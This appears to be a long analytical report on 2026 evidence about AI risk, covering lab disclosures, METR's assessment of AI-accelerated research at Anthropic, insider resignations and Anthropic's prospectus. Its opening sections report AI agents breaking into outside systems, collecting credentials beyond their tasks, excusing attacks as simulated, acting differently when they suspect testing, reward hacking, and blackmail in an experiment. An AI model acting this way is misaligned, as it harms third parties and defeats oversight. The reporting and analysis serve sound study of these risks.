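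These models were misaligned in the sense that they did things their developers didn't want, often after writing that the action might be harmful or forbidden. The incidents give much less support to the stronger idea of an AI pursuing aims of its own. Nobody has reported a model in these incidents trying to save itself from replacement, as happened in the blackmail experiment. The models were mostly trying to complete the tasks people had set them. Some of OpenAI's agents drifted away from their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which was the closest match to the old argument about AI acquiring resources. OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed, because the training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.

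The incidents also weaken the objection to the blackmail experiment. Anthropic had to write a story in which every acceptable option failed. A year later, OpenAI and AISI accidentally created similar conditions by giving persistent agents tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. The experiment was a poor guide to the details, since the agents didn't blackmail anyone, but it correctly indicated that models under this kind of pressure may do harm to reach a goal.

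A model's belief that it is in a test can make its behavior better or worse, so "the model knew it was only a test" is a weak excuse. In the blackmail experiment, Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test. In the break-ins, Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets by claiming they were simulated. A model may behave well when it suspects that someone is judging its conduct and badly when it concludes that no real person can be hurt.

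Some observers thought the disclosures were advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta, who mockingly paraphrased Anthropic's announcement as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Its September assessment argued for a policy the company supports, a coordinated approach to pacing AI development. NPR and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, both pointed out that Meta's confirmation came within about a day of the launch of Muse Code, its coding agent.

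Publicity is the least convincing explanation in Meta's case. A company trying to show off its model's power would presumably have described what the model did, and Meta declined to. Senator Blunt Rochester also wrote to Meta, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and demanding federal testing standards and disclosure obligations (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). Anthropic's revised account is also hard to explain as publicity, since the company had first blamed the test and then blamed Claude.

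AISI sells no AI model, and its report exposed mistakes by its own staff. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted any part in it. Hugging Face had some interest in the story, since it boasted of using its own AI to detect and analyse the attack, but it gained nothing by making OpenAI's models look formidable. Its disclosure is therefore much better evidence that the attack happened than OpenAI's confession is. The confession is also weaker evidence of OpenAI's candour because it came after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack.

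Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers, but to learn why they did it, outsiders depend on transcripts that the AI companies hold. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine the records of all four of its incidents and question Anthropic's staff. METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and it wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones.

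## AI speeding up AI research: what an outside evaluator found inside Anthropic

Developers seem able to train their models to stop attacking strangers' computers, but that takes time, and they would have less of it if AI systems did much of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay, calls the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't reached that point, but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for and might increase the risk of people losing control.

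The claim that AI speeds up AI research matters more to the danger account than any other claim about what AI can do, because Bostrom's argument relies on capability growing faster than people can respond. A safeguard that takes six months to build is adequate for a slightly stronger model but may be useless if the next model is two generations ahead.

The same claim is also a strong selling point with investors, who would like to own a company whose product makes its next product better, especially if rivals can't catch up. A 2026 Chinese news report on the essay, published by 智东西, was headlined *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究*, which translates roughly as "AI giant about to go public urges you to pause AI research".

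### What people believe about their own speed

Much of the early evidence for a speed-up came from people who used AI and felt that it helped. In 2025, METR tested whether it did, in a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. For each of 246 real tasks from those projects, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3blue1brown. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

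So a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken them 119 minutes with it, but they would have guessed 80. They overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but decided that the data gave "an unreliable signal", according to FeedBagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data*. Programmers had started holding back the tasks they most wanted AI for, which would make AI look less useful than it is. METR (2026) quotes one who avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The 19% slowdown in the earlier trial is therefore a poor guide to the tools of 2026, but that trial is still a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own speed-up.

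In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic is about the most favourable place to check this, and in May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline, Claude was writing just over 80% of the code merged there, according to 智东西. At Google, AI was generating about half of new code in 2026. Amodei got the date wrong, but Claude's share at Anthropic had been in single digits before February 2025, so he was much closer to right about the direction than most people who ridiculed the prediction.

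AI's share of the code also doesn't measure its share of the research. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to work out what that implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research needs coding and thinking in fixed proportions, then even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much of each, and the amount of code could only double. An eightfold rise suggests that they have moved towards work that uses far more code. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

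Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with this conclusion, which depends on each line of code being as good as before. A reader of the forum version of Kwa's post objected that making code easier to produce lets a company try more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed company data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use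 of Claude for the work.

Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for models it had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR was therefore checking Anthropic's records without repeating the measurements.

METR's main yardstick was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The difficulty is that no two models have taken the same set of tests, and a score of 60% on an easy test means less than 40% on a hard one. The index deals with this through item response theory, a method that also serves for school examinations. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, on the same scale, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. In the standard form of the method:

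expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model two points higher should score 88%, and one four points higher should score 98%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, explains that it can therefore estimate the capability of a model tested on only some of the benchmarks.

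Under this formula, the first two points of improvement add 38 percentage points to the score, and the next two add only 10. The index is therefore weak once models get nearly everything right, because a large gain in capability then looks almost the same as a small one. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this limit.

Outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's index. Another reference page, *Epoch AI*, describes it as drawing on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public scores.

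### How much faster

METR's main estimate was that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. For example, if the index used to gain 10 points a year, it would now gain 19, which would have taken about 23 months at the old pace. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other figures.

| Estimate | Rate compared with before | One year's progress, in months at the old rate |
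|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 24 |

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how hard the benchmarks' tasks are. Changing the assumption about difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This range better indicates what the benchmarks alone can show, and at its lower end there is hardly any speed-up.

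METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to its progress. The first explanation would weaken METR's conclusion considerably.

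METR based its overall judgment of "about 2" partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team agreed with that judgment, but METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Tests of publicly available models provide some support. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every 7 months in the older trend. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By this measure too, progress is nearly twice as fast as it was. But Kinniment and colleagues also work at METR, and their tasks, like those in the index, mostly have answers that a program can check.

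### How much of it is AI

Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models came from a new training method that would have raised scores even if people had invented it without any help from AI.

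Money could also explain what METR saw. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That revenue pays for more computers and staff. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. Hiring is harder to dismiss, since one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor.

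METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure.

That 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2. On this simple reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about two thirds faster than it would otherwise be, which is still remarkable for a research organisation that was already expanding quickly.

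In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If staff overestimated by the same factor as the programmers in the 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 8 times, but nobody knows whether the bias grows as the tools improve. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's assessment from shortly before the Mythos announcement in April, put the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around 1.6 times.

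Both kinds of number can be right. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run, and the result may be useless. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, though METR could disclose that there were redactions. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR said the evidence it saw but couldn't share included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks.

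Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

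The explanation for the secrecy is plausible, because a method that doubles a laboratory's pace would be very valuable to its rivals. But a company with weak evidence could give the same explanation, so the secrecy doesn't support either account. Readers have only METR's opinion of material they can't see. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

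The credibility of that opinion depends on METR's independence. Anthropic controlled the evidence but not the methods or conclusions, and METR sells nothing. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings would have embarrassed the company.

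METR's finding is more credible than it would be if its evaluators had expected a dramatic result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### An error in the modest direction

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, in which the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

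The public sentence was accurate on one indicator, by a margin of 0.03, but it left readers with the wrong impression. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety framework uses it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research and not, say, more computing power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its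 July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, replied that the company already seemed to have met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This wording allowed the company to accept the conclusion without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

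Anthropic rounded down its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. This counts against the simple version of the hype account, in which a company about to sell shares would round up. It doesn't make Anthropic look especially candid, though, because a company that has set itself a threshold has a reason to report a number just below it.

Any report on something that is speeding up will give figures that are slightly out of date and therefore too low, but that innocent explanation can't account for the difference between two versions of the same report.

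It wasn't the only such error. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, but found that the evidence in the report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. That mistake presumably helped the report's argument that the risk was low. Anthropic's looser public statements have tended to err the other way, by overstating what AI can do, as with the 90% forecast and the "thousands of requests per second" in its espionage announcement. A few examples don't prove a pattern, but each error suited the company in the setting where it appeared.

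### Where the speed-up gives out

METR's conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. Much research isn't like that. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, gives figures from the company's ordinary work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

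These figures are self-reported, but OpenAI had little to gain from publishing a failure rate above half. They also suggest that benchmark results can differ widely from performance in daily work. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models complete about half of some new test tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At OpenAI, agents completed about half of tasks that take around three hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, but those differences probably don't account for all of a ninefold gap. Both sets of figures are rising quickly.

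For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from November, Epoch AI staff gave six recent models open-ended tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious flaw in anything meant to direct research.

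The kind of index METR uses as a yardstick can miss a large difference in usefulness. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Claude scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's own work. Such an index could also misjudge the difference between this year's models and last year's. Real ability may have grown less than the index suggests, or it may have grown more if benchmark scores are already close to the maximum.

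### From twice as fast to runaway progress

If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace for three years, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles again each year, to four and then eight times the old one, it will make 14 years' worth. METR's data cover one year of faster growth, too little to tell which of these paths Anthropic is on, although the scores of the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

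METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. People were still doing the research, with a lot of help from AI. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", meaning early hints that such contributions might come soon.

Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She starts from the doubled rate of progress and works out how much faster software must be improving. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software, meaning algorithms and designs that get more out of the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for the whole increase. If software used to supply half of all progress, its contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 for the total to go from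 1 to 2, so software has to improve three times as fast.

Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, if the two matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people work faster, so she suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. She notes that this is close to the 12 from Anthropic's Slack polls, but the agreement is weak evidence because the model is rough and the polls were emoji votes.

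Cotra argues that a better AI model will multiply labour further, which will produce a still better model sooner. That could happen, but under her own model of progress, doubling the overall pace again, from 2 to 4, requires the software part to rise from 1.5 to 3.5, or seven times its original rate. The labour multiplier then has to be 49, more than five times what the first doubling needed, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

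People who expect a runaway and people who don't disagree mainly about whether AI can supply that. Those who believe the boost to researchers rose from 1.6 in the spring to 12 in October can easily imagine another fivefold rise. Skeptics who remember the 2025 trial will point out that the 1.6 was one observer's estimate for engineering work and the 12 came from asking enthusiastic users how they felt.

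Bottlenecks could limit the acceleration sooner. Extra labour will help less if experiments run short of computing power or if humans still have to choose what to try next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. A forecast of runaway progress depends most on this finding, and Anthropic redacted the details behind it.

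## Warnings that cost the speaker: resignations and Anthropic's share offering

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that persuaded METR, but many people at AI companies work with such evidence every day. Critics can dismiss their claims about AI's power as promotion, since staff typically own shares in their employers. Their claims are harder to dismiss when the speaker loses something by giving the warning. In the autumn of 2026, several insiders gave such warnings, and Anthropic put a warning into a legal document that investors can sue over.

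### What four people gave up

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and Evan Hubinger publicly supported him the next day. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced his departure in The Atlantic on 3 October. The table compares them with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now warns about AI through a nonprofit.

| Person | What he did | Known cost to him |
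|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Quit OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it | Put about $2 million of shares at risk |
| Jacob Coxon | Quit Anthropic after four months | All his Anthropic shares |
| Evan Hubinger | Agreed with Coxon and kept his job | None reported |
| David Robinson | Quit OpenAI after three and a half years | His job; nobody has published a figure for his shares |

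New staff at Anthropic must stay six months before they own any of their promised shares. Coxon left two months short of that, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Nobody has published the size of his Anthropic grant, so Alexander's estimate that he gave up millions of dollars is a plausible guess. The timing is the most informative part, because someone who wanted only attention could have waited until November, collected his first shares and posted the same words just before Anthropic sold stock to the public.

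Alexander says that refusing to sign "could have cost" Kokotajlo $2 million. OpenAI said soon afterwards that it wouldn't cancel shares its former staff already owned, so he seems to have lost nothing. But he didn't know that when he refused, so the refusal was still a costly signal.

Robinson had been at OpenAI long enough to own a good deal of stock. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay, describes readers who wanted anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. One wrote that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. The call for disclosure is sensible, because without those figures nobody can tell how much a resignation cost the person who resigned.

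Hubinger's post is harder to classify. It appeared weeks before a share sale that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, and people widely read it as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. If he owns Anthropic shares, as most senior staff presumably do, the post made or lost him money depending on whether it attracted investors or put them off. The two sides disagree about which happened, so calling the post a costly signal would assume that one side is right.

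### What the leavers knew

Coxon's criticism was mostly about the future. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that the models know when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of working with them. Some coverage overstated his time at Anthropic. The headline on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gave it as three years, but he said in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that he split those years between OpenAI and Anthropic.

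One of Coxon's claims was about how people in the industry talk in private, which an insider is well placed to know. In the thread announcing his resignation, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. If the warnings were a sales pitch, these people should sound more alarmed in public than in private, the opposite of what he reported.

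Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, wrote about what he had already seen. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, "which it calls 'iterative deployment'", and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He adds that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, and cites the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman had praised the same approach in April as the useful lesson of GPT-2, but Robinson wants the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

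Coxon gave up more than Robinson, as far as anyone has documented, and his sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says about the end of the decade. But his claim is harder to check because it is about the future. Robinson's resignation is weaker evidence of belief, but he described working practices he knew at first hand, and one of the failures he cited is on the public record.

Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) that Coxon provided no evidence and hardly any detail about how AI would kill everyone. He calls the episode criti-hype. This is fair about the posts, although confidentiality makes it hard for staff to publish evidence. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's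 chief futurist until July, responded that nobody could judge the decision until the public knew what kind of information was involved. Confidentiality is therefore one reason a sincere insider might give a warning without evidence, but someone who has no evidence could also use it as an excuse.

Jones still thinks that AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure is a serious risk, and that round-number predictions of extinction distract from it.

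### Leaving, staying and believing

If Coxon and Hubinger share the same fear, that fear alone doesn't explain why one left and the other stayed. Lawfare considered this problem after Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. People who think AI safety is the world's most important problem give up perhaps their best chance to work on it when they leave a leading AI company, so honest believers would leave only if they had concluded that the company no longer supported the work. On this reading, a resignation is evidence about the employer as well as about AI. Lawfare also considered the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had learned its systems would never be dangerous enough to need a special safety team and was reallocating its staff.

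A public resignation is much stronger evidence of what someone believes than staying is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a given year 2% of staff who seriously feared extinction would quit publicly at a real sacrifice, and 0.1% of those who didn't fear it would do the same. Believers would then be 20 times as likely to resign this way, so someone who began at even odds should be about 95% sure that a person who does so is sincere. But 98% of believers and 99.9% of non-believers would stay. These rates are so close that Hubinger's decision to keep his job is hardly evidence against his sincerity.

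### Are people outside the companies as worried?

Alexander first argues that the warnings are sincere because experts with no stake in the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. He relies on the 2024 round of a repeated survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Over half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

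*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey's 2023 round. Grace's team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading venues for AI research. It had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%, according to AI Impacts. The team paid participants, and the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk.

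Each respondent got one of three questions at random. The basic version asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and the third asked about the next 100 years only. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at around 10% or more. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the one about losing control. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the basic version's. Respondents evidently hadn't worked out their probabilities carefully.

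Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded to the survey, and those frightened of AI may have been more likely to reply than those uninterested in the subject. Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by pointing out that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. So the most worried respondents didn't produce the result. As a crude lower limit, even if everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, between 6% and 8% of all the researchers contacted, over a thousand people, would still put it at around 10% or more.

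The same check also shows a weakness. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, their answer isn't worth much as a forecast. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Grace claims only that her figures show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to what people used to say.

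"Just as concerned" is too strong. The basic question had no deadline, and half of those who answered it in 2023 said 5% or less. Hubinger gave more than 10% for the next ten years alone, and Kokotajlo says about 80%. The 2024 figures are closer to Hubinger's but still have no deadline. Insiders' numbers also refer to different outcomes. Hubinger meant AI killing everyone, while Amodei's 25%, according to Axios, was the chance of things going "really, really badly".

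Some of Alexander's independent experts are less independent than he suggests. He says Geoffrey Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton left a job at Google in 2023 to give his warnings. He lists Paul Christiano among those who left the industry. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, but Axios reports that he joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned, five weeks before Alexander's essay. None of this makes either man insincere. Hinton gave up his job to speak freely, and Christiano warned when he joined the board that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence without better alignment.

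The part of the argument that still holds is enough to refute the idea that AI companies invented the fear of extinction to sell their products. A large minority of researchers, most of them academics, take that fear seriously. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

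### Fears older than the companies

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders voiced these fears before they had companies. Besides the 2013 debate, he cites a podcast from July 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI. Amodei said he worked mainly on safety, on a two-person team with Christiano. He also worried about an arms race in which AI developers would neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. That year Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

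This is about the strongest evidence of sincerity possible, because Amodei was making the case inside a small company, to a colleague who thought it was bad for business.

But Anthropic's leaders founded the company partly because they held this belief, and it has attracted staff who share it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people chosen at random. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large such a selection effect can be. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median risk of about 50% before it began, ten times the median in Grace's 2023 survey. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to differences in question wording and to AI progress between the two surveys.

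Samuel Marks writes that the most senior people at AI companies are the most concerned. They could be more concerned because they know more, or because the earliest recruits were the most committed believers and have since been promoted.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic's researchers have a 70% chance of sincerely fearing catastrophe if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it isn't, because the company hires people who are already afraid. Even perfect proof of their sincerity would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which would move a listener from even odds to a 58% chance that the danger is real. To become much more confident, the listener would need a reason to think that these researchers would have stopped worrying if they had seen reassuring evidence.

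Sincere warnings can also sell things, as Serazio argued. The website The State of AI argued in September that for five years Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction with unusually little downside, and that doing so had helped to distinguish its products from competitors'. It predicted that this would change when the company had to describe the risks in a share prospectus that its officers and directors would sign.

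### 69,800 words of risk

Anthropic published that prospectus on 26 October. Every company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must describe the risks to investors. Anthropic's list takes up 90 to 94 of about 300 pages, depending on who counted.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of this section with the equivalent in other technology companies' filings.

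| Company | Words on risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum (quantum computers) | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

Anthropic wrote more than four times as much as Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. Fear of extinction doesn't seem to be the main reason, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words without covering that subject. Much of Anthropic's list is about ordinary business, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments for computing equipment that it may not need.

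In the best-known sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic says "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the sentence in full. Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the prospectus, Anthropic reports that some people are concerned but doesn't say whether it agrees with them.

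The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who is himself worried about extinction, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Playing down the danger suggests that Anthropic wasn't using fear to sell shares, although journalists found the sentence about existential risk within hours and put it in their headlines.

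Other passages are more specific. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it had said only that it couldn't rule this out. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models had got into outsiders' systems during tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that models have become better at hiding their objectives and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

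In the prospectus, Anthropic also makes its case to investors, predicting that AI will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, shareholders are paying for the development that frightens Hubinger most. Anthropic even presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

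### Why a lawyer would list the end of the world

American law gives companies a strong incentive to list every risk they can think of. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the prospectus misstated something important or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, while its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. Damages roughly equal the fall in the shares' value below the offer price. On an offering of $81 billion, a 30% fall would expose Anthropic to claims of up to about $24 billion.

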